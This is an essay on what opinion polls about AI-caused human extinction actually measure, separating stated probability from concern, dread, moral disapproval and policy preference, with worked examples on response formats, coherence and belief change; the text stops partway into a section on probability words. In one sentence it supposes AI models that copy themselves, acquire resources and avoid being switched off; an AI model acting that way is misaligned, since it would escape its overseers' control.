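# What AI extinction polls measure: separating belief about probability from concern, dread and policy preference

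## What the polls ask, and what a probability bound needs

In opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI) and extinction, members of the public say whether AI might destroy humanity, how much the prospect worries them, or what they want governments and companies to do about it. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults separate questions about worry, the risk of extinction within 10 and within 50 years, a pause in AI research, and regulation. By autumn 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, US pollsters were publishing new results on AI almost every week.

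Readers often take the results for probabilities. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, a commentary on one of the September polls, describes its subject as the "odds" that AI will lead to extinction. That reading is right only if answers report respondents' *credence*, which is how likely they think the event is, as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who must plan for AI without an agreed probability of catastrophe could then use the polls to set reasonable lower and upper bounds on it. But even a large sample can't provide those bounds if respondents are expressing fear, anger at AI companies or a wish for regulation.

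### The polls of autumn 2026

Politico published a poll on 16 September 2026 for which the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, so 63% rated it moderate or higher. Public First also ran the poll in five other countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that the "almost certain" answer averaged 12% across the six countries, and that 22% to 33% of respondents, depending on the country, rated the danger very low or saw none.

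In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So some of the 73% may have been thinking of human misuse rather than a machine acting on its own.

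Within days of the Politico poll, writers had turned its figures into several different claims. Politico's own summary, which Common Dreams quoted, was that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", a claim about what is possible. Landymore's (2026) *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* made it a claim about emotion. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account of the six-country results, described a spreading panic. Talking Points Memo wrote first about the odds of extinction and, in the next paragraph, about the depth of negative feeling about AI, "ranging from hate to fear". Irtafax warned its readers that the numbers reflect public fears and are not a scientific estimate of a probability. All of them were describing the same few answers to the same questionnaire, so we need to go back to what those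 answers literally mean.

### Five forms of question

A respondent who answers honestly and takes every word at face value commits herself to different things depending on the form of the question. Polls on AI use five forms of question, about concern, possibility, likelihood in words, likelihood as a number, and policy.

Quinnipiac's question is about concern, as is one in a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters in early March 2026, in which 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans. Pew Research Center (2025) also asks about emotion, namely whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people *feel* more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. People who say they are concerned report a state of mind. They presumably think the event is bad and also possible, since it would be odd to worry about something they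 rule out, but they haven't said how likely they think it is.

People who assign very different probabilities to extinction can report the same level of concern. Suppose one respondent gives human extinction a probability of 1 in 10,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, so she could reasonably be very concerned. Her neighbour, who puts the probability at 50%, is also very concerned, although his estimate is 5,000 times higher. An answer of "not so concerned" is no more informative, because someone who thinks extinction is as likely as not, but expects it long after his death, may honestly give that answer. Changes over time are also ambiguous. In Pew's series, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 50% in June 2025, which could be because people found harm more likely, found it worse, or simply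 liked AI less.

Possibility questions use the word "could". In October 2026 the polling organisation Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that favours strong AI regulation, published a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that 65%, 61% and 60% in the three states agreed that AI "could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity". Taken literally, agreeing requires only a credence above zero. It may require even less than that suggests, because a risk is itself a possibility of harm, so the statement is about the possibility of a possibility. Voters who put the probability of extinction at 1 in 10,000 and voters who put it at 50% should both agree.

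In conversation, though, "could" usually means more than bare possibility, and a respondent may assume that a pollster wouldn't ask about something with a 1 in 10,000 chance. She then agrees only if she thinks the probability is high enough to be worth mentioning. That threshold varies between respondents, and the pollster never learns what it is. If respondents read the question this way, a "yes" still doesn't reveal their probability, and a "no" may mean only that it falls below their threshold, not that it is zero.

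Quinnipiac combines the concern form with the possibility form and also asks about a threat rather than extinction itself. Its respondents were concerned that AI systems *could potentially threaten* survival, and a threat can last for decades without coming true.

Likelihood in words looks much closer to credence. In late October 2025, Android Central reported, 53% of Americans in a Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". Between 29 May and 3 June 2026 the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, gave the share who thought extinction from AI likely as 27%. The two propositions are nearly the same, and the later poll has about half the share of the earlier one. One covers registered voters and the other Americans in general, and their answer options need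 not have matched, so the gap can't count as a change of mind. It does suggest that "likely" is a soft unit. (How far the response format alone moves such answers is a matter for the next section.)

Strictly, an event is likely when its probability is above one half. "Somewhat likely" has no such threshold, and the answers on the Politico scale are even harder to convert into probabilities. "Almost certain" describes the event, and a respondent who picks it and means it literally must have a credence somewhere above 0.9. But "significant" and "moderate" describe a *risk*. In ordinary speech, and in much professional risk assessment, people call a risk significant when the chance and the harm taken together are large, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction might well qualify. The middle answers therefore invite even literal respondents to weigh how bad the outcome would be.

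The median and mean credence in the US sample both depend on what probability each answer stands for. When respondents are ranked by alarm, the middle one falls in the "moderate" group, so the median is whatever probability "moderate" stands for. If "almost certain" stands for 0.95, "significant" for 0.5 and "moderate" for 0.25, and everyone else counts as zero, the mean is about 33%. If "significant" is changed to 0.05 and "moderate" to 0.01, which are defensible readings for human extinction, the mean drops to about 17%, nearly all of it from the people who chose "almost certain".

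Verbal questions can also leave the time horizon open or ask about harm only under a certain condition. The wording is "one day" in Politico's summary and "eventually" in the Data for Progress poll. If the chance of extinction were a steady 0.1% a year, the chance over ten years would be about 1% and over a thousand years about 63%, since 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63. Someone who held that view could truthfully call extinction unlikely or likely, depending on the horizon she had in mind. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, half of Americans rated significant harm to humanity from advanced AI as very likely *if developers build it without proper safeguards*. Suppose one of them puts the chance of harm at 80% without safeguards and 5% with them, and thinks there is a 90% chance that developers will adopt them. Her overall credence in harm is 0.1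 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 12.5%, even though she honestly answered "very likely" to the survey's conditional question. Her credence in extinction could be lower still, since "significant harm" may fall far short of it.

Numerical questions remove most of this vagueness. The questionnaire in GovAI's *Appendix B*, from a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, asked how likely each of several global risks was to happen within the next ten years. Respondents moved a slider and were told that 0% meant the event would certainly not happen and 100% that it certainly would. The list includes recessions and terrorist attacks, which humanity would survive, but the same wording would work for extinction. A respondent who answers literally commits to one number for one event over one period. That number is her *stated probability*, and much of what follows is about whether it equals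 her credence.

Policy questions ask respondents what they want others to do. In the Politico poll, 48% thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports similar results from a poll released on 8 October by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 8 in 10 wanted AI kept under human control.

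A person can give any of these answers at any credence, including zero. She may want AI slowed because of her job, or because she distrusts the people in charge (74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies). Someone at 50% may oppose a national pause because he expects other countries to continue. There is a hint in the Politico data that credence and support for a pause vary separately. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks the results down by 2024 vote, with 17% of both Trump and Harris voters in the "almost certain" group, but 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters wanting a pause. The subgroups have wider margins of error, and Harris voters chose "significant" more often, so the comparison is only suggestive. But anyone who inferred credence from support for a pause would find a partisan gap at the top of the scale where the likelihood question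 shows none.

### The terms, and one family's illness

So far, "concern", "fear" and "likelihood" have had their everyday meanings. The later sections rely on the differences between them, which are easiest to see in an ordinary example.

A doctor tells a mother that a boy at her son's school has a rare brain infection, and that her son has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching it. She believes the doctor, so her *credence* is 0.0001. The infection usually kills, so its *severity*, meaning how bad the event would be if it happened, is high. She tells her sister she is very worried, which is *concern*, a report that can rise with likelihood, severity or both. She also feels *dread*, the fear of a hazard that people see as catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary, and gets up at night to check that her son is breathing. Then she learns that the headmaster knew about the case for a week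 and told nobody. Her judgment that he acted wrongly is *moral disapproval*, which is aimed at whoever creates a risk. Her *policy preference* is to shut the school until every child has been tested.

Any one of these could change while her credence stayed at 1 in 10,000. A new drug that cures the infection would make it less severe and probably reduce her dread. If the headmaster had told the parents at once, she would have had nothing to disapprove of, but her son's chance of falling ill might have been the same.

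Suppose there is also a father whose son shares a bedroom with the sick boy, and whose doctor puts the chance at one in two. If a pollster asked both parents how concerned they are that the infection could threaten their child's life, both would say "very". The pollster would correctly report that 100% of parents in this sample of two are very concerned.

The mother later says at a school meeting that the infection is "bound to spread". Her credence hasn't changed; she says it because she is angry and wants the governors to act. Survey researchers call this *expressive responding*, which means giving an answer to show an attitude or an allegiance rather than to report a belief. More generally, an answer is *mixed* if it depends on credence and also on severity, dread, disapproval or policy preference. A mixed answer can be sincere. Someone who is frightened and has never thought about probabilities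 may give a high number because a low one feels like a failure to take the matter seriously.

Pollsters can ask about some of these attitudes directly. In a survey published in July by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), respondents were asked whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. This item measures disapproval and doesn't mention likelihood. In a September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports worry separately from policy preference. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but they would slow development rather than stop it.

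The separation is sharpest in Jain's data, where 27% of voters thought extinction likely but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the electorate thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. These voters may not have meant a probability above one half by "likely", because people who really expected the end of humanity would surely care more. Or they may have meant it, but think of extinction as remote or beyond anything a politician could affect. The poll data are consistent with both explanations, but they do show that a high stated likelihood and a high priority are different things to measure.

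### Priors, bounds and public opinion

A *prior* is the probability someone assigns to an event before a given piece of evidence arrives. For events with a track record, such as house fires, an insurer can base the prior on counts. Nobody has counts for human extinction by AI. Some decision theorists respond that when no single probability is justified, a decision-maker should stop pretending to have one and work with a *set of priors*, the whole range of probability assignments she treats as admissible. A *probability bound* is then the lowest or the highest probability of the event within that set. If P is the set and E is the event, the bounds are

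lower bound = min of p(E) over all p in P

upper bound = max of p(E) over all p in P

If a planner's set of priors contains every value from 0.001 to 0.2, its lower bound is 0.001 and its upper bound is 0.2. (If a set has no smallest or largest member, the bound is the limiting value.) The ends of the range can matter more than its middle. Under cautious decision rules, such as the maxmin rule described in a later section, the planner judges each option by the least favourable prior in the set. Adding a single prior of 0.9 may therefore change what she ought to do, even if she thinks 0.9 is far-fetched.

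Someone has to decide which priors to include. A planner who picks the range herself can be accused of picking it to suit her conclusion, whereas a poll comes from outside. Fairness is another argument for using polls, since the public would bear the catastrophe, and a set of priors that leaves out what a large part of the public believes seems to disregard the people at risk. One objection is that popularity is not evidence. Talking Points Memo warned, in discussing the Politico results, that this is not an issue on which to assume "that majority opinion is a good proxy for reality". A defender of the fairness argument could accept this, since she wants to include the public's beliefs out of respect for the people who hold them, whether or not the beliefs are accurate. But her argument applies only to poll answers that express beliefs. If a respondent ticked "almost certain" out of anger,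 leaving out 0.95 doesn't disregard her view of the probability.

The 63% in the Politico poll is a share of people, but the planner could easily mistake it for a probability. It doesn't directly measure how probable extinction is, or even how probable anyone thinks it is. If every adult in a country had a credence of 0.02 and called that a moderate risk, the poll would come out at 100%. To set a bound, the planner needs the credences people actually hold for a stated event by a stated date. Of the five forms, only the numerical question asks for these.

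### A model of a mixed answer

One equation is enough to organise the evidence in the sections that follow. Write a respondent's answer as

A = f(c, s, d, m, q, r)

where c is her credence, s the severity she sees in the outcome, d her dread, m her moral disapproval, q her policy preference and r the response format, meaning the wording, the options and the scale. Concern doesn't appear among the inputs because it is itself a kind of answer, one that rises with both c and s.

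Reading the answer as credence alone assumes that, for each format, f reduces to a function of credence, A = g_r(c). Once credence and format are fixed, severity, dread, disapproval and policy preference must make no difference to the answer. Concern and policy questions violate this by design. The function g_r must also rise with credence, and the analyst must know its shape. The natural assumption for a slider is g_r(c) = c, but there is none for "moderate risk". The function must be the same for everybody, or two people with the same credence could give different answers, one choosing "significant" and the other "moderate". All respondents must also have the same event and horizon in mind.

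If the first condition fails, poll answers can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the data. Suppose people answer a slider with their credence plus a tenth of their dread, where dread runs from 0 to 1. A respondent with a credence of 0.01 and a dread of 1 then states 0.11, as does a respondent with a credence of 0.11 and no dread. The stated number alone doesn't separate credence from dread, and interviewing ten thousand more people doesn't help, because a bigger sample reduces only sampling error. Politico's margin of 2.2 points covers only that error. Fox News makes the same point in its note on methods and adds that question wording and order can influence results.

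The condition still allows dread and credence to go together, as they should, because people who think a disaster likely have more reason to fear it. A correlation between fear and stated probability therefore doesn't prove that the answer is mixed. Dread may even raise credence, if a frightened person sincerely comes to believe that the disaster is near. Her answer would then report her credence accurately, and any fault would lie in how she formed it. A single poll can't distinguish her from the mother at the school meeting, who overstated what she believed. Researchers have to vary the severity or the dread of an outcome while holding fixed what respondents know about its chances, and see whether the stated probability changes. They also need a separate check on whether the belief changed with it.

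## Do the answers behave like probabilities?

Researchers can test a stated probability without knowing anything about the respondent's fears, because credences have to obey certain rules. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) sets out the usual standards. Judgments are *coherent* if they fit the axioms of probability, and they *correspond* if they agree with what happens in the world. We can't check forecasts of human extinction against the outcome. For questions without a known answer, the paper uses two weaker standards, that people give similar answers to comparable questions and different answers to dissimilar ones. We can add that a credence should change when its holder learns something relevant.

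### One sample and two formats

A 2% chance is the same as a 1 in 50 chance, so someone who has a credence should report the same one in either notation. The most striking failure of this test comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the main event, in which specialists and *superforecasters* (generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) gave probabilities for threats to humanity and then spent four months discussing them.

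The organisers also put the questions to 912 college graduates from the general public. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and 5% for extinction from any cause. Their AI figure fell between those of the superforecasters, who finished the tournament at 0.38%, and the AI specialists, who finished at 3%. Ezra Karger, who led the project, recalled in an interview that he first wondered whether asking the experts had taught them anything (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024).

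The team then went back to the same sample with a different question. Respondents now saw ten events with known probabilities, among them a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). After reading the list, they filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 1 in 30 million, and for extinction from any cause it was 1 in 15 million. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the AI figure had fallen by a factor of

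(1/50) ÷ (1/30,000,000) = 600,000

In expected deaths, that is the difference between 160 million and about 270.

Asking for a percentage may push answers up. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so a respondent who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may pick a number near the bottom of that range. Few people would think to type 0.0000033%, which is about 1 in 30 million. Karger suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI. Asked whether that meant no chance of extinction, she answered, in his paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." If so, the public's 2% meant "very small", and 1 in 30 million is closer to what people believe.

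The rare examples may instead have pushed answers down. Respondents who have just read about lightning and presidents may assume that the researchers expect an answer in that region, or may borrow a number from the list. Karger describes a follow-up in which his team removed the rarest examples, and several respondents then chose the lowest number still on offer. If they had had a particular probability in mind, shortening the list should not have changed it. He adds that they may only have been trying to say that the risk is very low. In that case, they would have chosen the lowest option whatever its number was.

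The "1-in-X" notation can also mislead respondents. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may go by the size of the denominator and take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. A respondent who made this mistake would have typed a very large X to report a very large risk. But the paper also suggests using frequencies rather than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, so it isn't obvious which format pollsters should treat as the default.

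No published experiment on extinction appears to have separated the two readings. The tournament's follow-up changed the notation and added the examples at the same time. Respondents were also answering for the second time, which may have suggested to them that their earlier answers were wrong. A better design would have four groups, with half the respondents answering in percentages and half in the "1-in-X" form, and half of each seeing the examples of rare events. If the examples cause the drop, people who use the "1-in-X" form without them should stay near 1 in 50. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* comes closest. Its three studies tested whether a list of comparison risks makes estimates more accurate and more consistent across numerical scales, but they used low-likelihood hazards for which researchers can check accuracy. In 2024 Karger said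 that a larger experiment on low-probability forecasts, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, was under way and had so far collected only a few hundred people's answers. He also said that nobody had yet tried the second format on the superforecasters or the specialists, so their estimates may also change with the format.

The median for AI relative to the median for all causes together changed little with the format. It was 40% when respondents answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in the "1-in-X" form. Both medians were smaller in the "1-in-X" form, by a similar factor, and AI stayed below the total, as it should. Respondents as a group seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea of how large any of the dangers is.

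### Zeros, ones and fifties

Rethink Priorities' two 2023 polls seem at first to be another case of format changing the answer. The April poll offered verbal options, and 66% of US adults called extinction from AI within ten years "not at all likely". Six weeks later, Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage and reported a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. Those figures seem high for a population that had mostly dismissed the idea in April.

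But the June question was about extinction by 2100, 77 years away. If the yearly risk is constant, a 15% chance over those 77 years means about a 2% chance over ten, since 1 − 0.85^(10/77) ≈ 0.02. A respondent who believed this could have chosen "not at all likely" in April and written 15 in June without changing her mind, if she counts 2% as not at all likely. The April poll also asked about the next 50 years, and 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely in that period, compared with 9% for ten years. So the different horizons may explain a good part of the gap, though we can't tell how much because the two polls had different samples.

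A more basic problem with the June answers is that "what the public thinks" depends heavily on how the analyst summarises them. The most common answer was about 1%, half the population gave 15% or less, and a minority of high answers pulled the mean up to 26%. An estimated 13% would answer exactly zero. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the respondent's mind, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Most of the 13% probably meant something like "too small to bother with". A planner who uses the lowest answer in the sample as her lower bound would get zero from any poll of this kind.

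The 15% is also more than seven times the tournament's 2%, even though both surveys asked the public for a percentage and set the date at 2100. The tournament sampled college graduates, whereas Rethink Priorities adjusted its sample to match US adults. The Rethink Priorities questionnaire was also about a public statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most respondents supported the statement, and reading it may have raised some answers. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who answer in probabilities don't necessarily understand what the different numbers imply, and that the wording and the options could strongly affect the answers.

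Some respondents answer 50% when they have no idea how likely an event is. In surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, researchers had noticed too many answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies of this "blip" and found that it disappeared when they replaced an open-ended question with a scale that showed explicit options. They concluded that some people who don't know the answer think "fifty-fifty" and write 50. Economists have the same problem. *What can we learn from the fifties?*, on the use of survey expectations in economic models, calls researchers "particularly embarrassed" by the large number of answers at 50%, some of which are probably uninformative.

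For rare events, this habit badly distorts the mean. Suppose 80 of 100 respondents put extinction at 1%, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50. The median is 1%, but the mean is 10.8%, and 10 points of that come from the people who had no idea. A planner looking for an upper bound would wrongly conclude that a fifth of the sample believes the chance is 50%. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, proposed redistributing the excess fifties statistically, because decision analysts who take them at face value go wrong. Pollsters can also ask respondents whether they meant their answer as an estimate. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and then say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. With a question like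 that, Rethink Priorities could have told how much of the gap between 1% and 26% came from worried people and how much from people who didn't know.

### Horizons and rival threats

Coherence is easier to check, since it requires only that a person's answers fit together. Extinction within ten years is also extinction within a thousand, so a coherent person can't give the longer period a lower probability. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about both periods. 18% called the end of the human race at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% said the same of the next thousand. Rethink Priorities' figures also rise with the length of the period, from 9% for 10 years to 22% for 50. The public as a whole clearly took the period into account, though these are shares of the whole sample and some individuals could still have got the order wrong.

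It is harder to say whether the shares rise by the right amount. If the risk is constant, extinction within a millennium becomes more likely than not once the risk per decade passes about 0.7%, because 1 − 0.993^100 ≈ 0.5. About 30% of YouGov's respondents rated extinction within a millennium as less than "somewhat likely". Taken literally, their answers imply a risk below 0.7% in the coming decade, unless they think that the next few decades are unusually dangerous and that later ones will be safe. Probably few of them had worked this out, and some may just find the end of humanity hard to believe in.

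YouGov also asked about nine possible causes of extinction, this time without a deadline. Nuclear weapons came first, with 70% calling them at least somewhat likely to end the human race, followed by world war (67%) and an act of God (62%). AI had 44%, ahead of a global inability to have children (36%) and an alien invasion (25%). Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause, and nuclear war again came first with 42%, while AI came last of the five specific threats with 4%. These rankings date from 2023 and may well have changed since, but the two pollsters got a similar order with different questions, and it is one that an informed person could hold. Politics also played a part, since Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to choose climate change. Some respondents may have chosen the danger that people on their side are supposed to worry about.

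The percentages behind the ranking make much less sense as probabilities. Since 70% and 62% add up to 132%, at least 32% of respondents must have called both nuclear weapons and an act of God at least somewhat likely to end the human race. Humanity can end only once, so if "somewhat likely" means a probability above one half, nobody can coherently say it of two separate causes. Either about a third of Americans have credences that add up to more than 1, or many people call a chance somewhat likely when they think it is well below one half. The second explanation is more believable, so AI's 44% doesn't mean that 44% of Americans put the chance above one half.

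YouGov found another inconsistency in the answers to its questions about concern. Early in the survey, before any cause had been mentioned, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. YouGov calls this an example of the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. That would be right if concern were a probability, but people are also more concerned about worse outcomes, and humanity's end "some day" could be painless, unlike nuclear war. The safer conclusion is that people report more concern when a cause is named, which would also raise the concern reported in polls that ask only about AI.

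However, respondents did not simply repeat their concerns when asked about likelihood. An act of God ranked third for likelihood but sixth for concern, behind AI, pandemics and climate change. Many people evidently thought it likely but did not worry much about it, perhaps because they expect to be saved.

Coherence tests can also help sort respondents. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, cite earlier research in which giving more weight to people whose answers obeyed the rules of probability made the group's judgment more accurate. A pollster could ask for the probability of extinction from AI and of extinction from any cause, then recalculate the results without the respondents who gave AI the higher number. Nobody knows whether the gain in accuracy carries over to extinction, because it came from questions whose answers researchers could check.

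### What an evening at Harvard changed

A credence should also respond to evidence, and probability theory says something about how. For any event E and any possible finding F,

p(E) = p(F) × p(E given F) + p(not F) × p(E given not F)

In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, a group of AI sceptics put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the group would have raised this to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and that they gave this finding about a 1% chance. To be coherent, they should lower their estimate to about 0.09% if there is no such finding by 2030, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%. The small chance of a large rise has to balance the large chance of a small fall. So nobody with coherent credences can *expect* a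 talk to make them more pessimistic, because if they did, they should be more pessimistic already.

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with a moderator, Greg Kestin, for about 35, and took audience questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how probable attendees thought it was, before and after the event, that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded.

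Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% option to the 60–80% option, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range. The change in the median overstates the effect, since the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

People who had heard less about the subject were more likely to change their answers. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, 60% went up and nobody went down. Of those who had heard a great deal, 22% went up and 3% went down. Among ten self-described experts, nobody went up and two went down. Beliefs should behave roughly like this, since a newcomer learns much more than an expert from an hour of argument. The newcomers' one-sided movement isn't a sign of incoherence, because everybody heard the same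 arguments, and if these were better than the newcomers had expected, all of them should have moved the same way.

Fear and politeness could produce the same pattern. Kestin and Soares concede that people who have just heard a case for extinction may feel social pressure to report a higher risk, even anonymously. They take the accompanying rise in confidence as a sign that people changed their beliefs, but someone who leaves a talk frightened may well feel surer too. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with that title, and its median estimate before the talk was already 50%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in the 2023 survey from which Kestin and Soares adapted their question, though they typed in their own numbers and their question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. One of the two authors was also the speaker, which is a reason for someone else to repeat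 the exercise.

The response options limit what we can learn about the numbers. Everything below 5% shared a single option, labelled "very unlikely or impossible", while the range from 5% to 95% had five. An attendee whose estimate fell from 4% to 1 in 30 million would have counted as unchanged. The whole discrepancy between the tournament's two formats would fit within this option. The middle option included the words "roughly a coin flip", which made it an obvious choice for anyone without an opinion.

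People who have thought hard about the subject change their estimates much less. In the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The AI specialists' median estimate for extinction dropped from 6% to 3%, but Karger is wary of reading much into that. If the Harvard newcomers resemble the wider public, a large part of the public could change its estimates in one evening. A poll taken during a month of alarming AI news would then record real beliefs that might not last until the next poll.

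### Where researchers can check the answers

Even so, ordinary people can give informative probabilities. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) review evidence from national surveys that ask people for the chances of events in their own lives. Reported probabilities correlate significantly with whether the event later happens. In the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans, the average probability people give for surviving to a certain age is very close to the figure in life tables, which record how many people of each age survive. The answers also vary with smoking, drinking, health and education as one would expect from studies of mortality.

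This is good evidence that survey respondents can have credences and report them, but it doesn't transfer easily to extinction. People know a lot about their own survival because they have watched parents and friends grow old and heard from doctors about their blood pressure. Nobody has comparable cases to draw on for AI. The test is also easy to do well on, because survival into old age has a middling probability. A respondent who has no idea and writes 50% is only ten points out if the true chance is 60%, but too high by a factor of 15 million if it is 1 in 30 million. An average can also match the life table when many of the individual answers are poor, as long as the errors cancel. That is fine for forecasting pension costs, but a planner who wants the ends of a range needs the highest and lowest individual answers to be right.

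We would like to know how accurate public estimates are for events that are both rare and countable. Karger tried a small demonstration on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. He asked her for the chance that a given person in the US would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed lower than 1 in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that allergies to stings were probably a bit more common than fatal lightning strikes and moved to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000, so after hearing about a reference event she went from at least twenty times too low to nearly correct. Karger stressed that he didn't know whether this works on average.

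Here the rare example raised the estimate, so lists of reference events don't always lower answers. Rodriguez could also use the example because she knew something about how lightning compares with stings. A respondent comparing lightning with the end of humanity has much less to go on. The list gives her a useful sense of what small numbers look like, but no information about AI.

### More likely or less likely, but by how much?

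A planner can read poll answers as probabilities only if g_r(c), the function defined earlier that turns credence into an answer, returns the credence itself. The tournament's result rules this out for at least one of its two formats, and perhaps for both. Because it doesn't show which, a planner who wanted the public's median probability of extinction from AI could defend either 0.02 or 0.00000003, and her choice would reflect a response format more than a belief. Answers of 50% and 0% add to the problem because they fall where someone setting bounds would look.

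An *ordinal* reading takes a higher answer to mean only that the person thinks the event is more likely. This requires much weaker assumptions, because the exact shape of the function no longer matters. Most of the evidence for this reading is decent. People give higher answers for longer horizons, they put nuclear weapons above AI in two polls, and smokers expect to die sooner than non-smokers do. But much of this evidence compares answers from the same person or group. Comparing two people is riskier, since one respondent's 5% and another's 1% may both mean "very unlikely".

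Another advantage of YouGov's ranking is that every threat on the list ended in human extinction, so differences in how bad the outcome was can't explain why nuclear weapons ranked above AI, although some causes may frighten people more than others. Most polls ask about extinction alongside job losses, fraud or terrorist attacks, and respondents who compare such unequal harms may let the size of a harm affect their estimate of its probability.

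## How the badness of an outcome raises its stated probability

The standard theory of rational choice treats an outcome's probability and its badness as separate quantities, which the decision-maker multiplies. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, gives the example of Andy, who hears that the chance of rain is 30%. Getting wet is worth −100 to him and carrying an umbrella −10. Going without the umbrella has an expected value of 0.3 × −100, or −30, which is worse than −10, so he should take it. If he were wearing an expensive suit, he would have more reason to take it, but the chance of rain would still be 30%.

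People's answers don't always separate how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be. Severity may change the number they attach to a word like "likely", or make them prefer guessing too high to guessing too low. They may also include severity deliberately, because they take "risk" to mean likelihood and harm together.

### Warts, ulcers and skin cancer

In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton asked people to work out what probability a doctor had in mind when telling a patient there was a "slight chance" of some condition. The conditions included warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, according to *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*.

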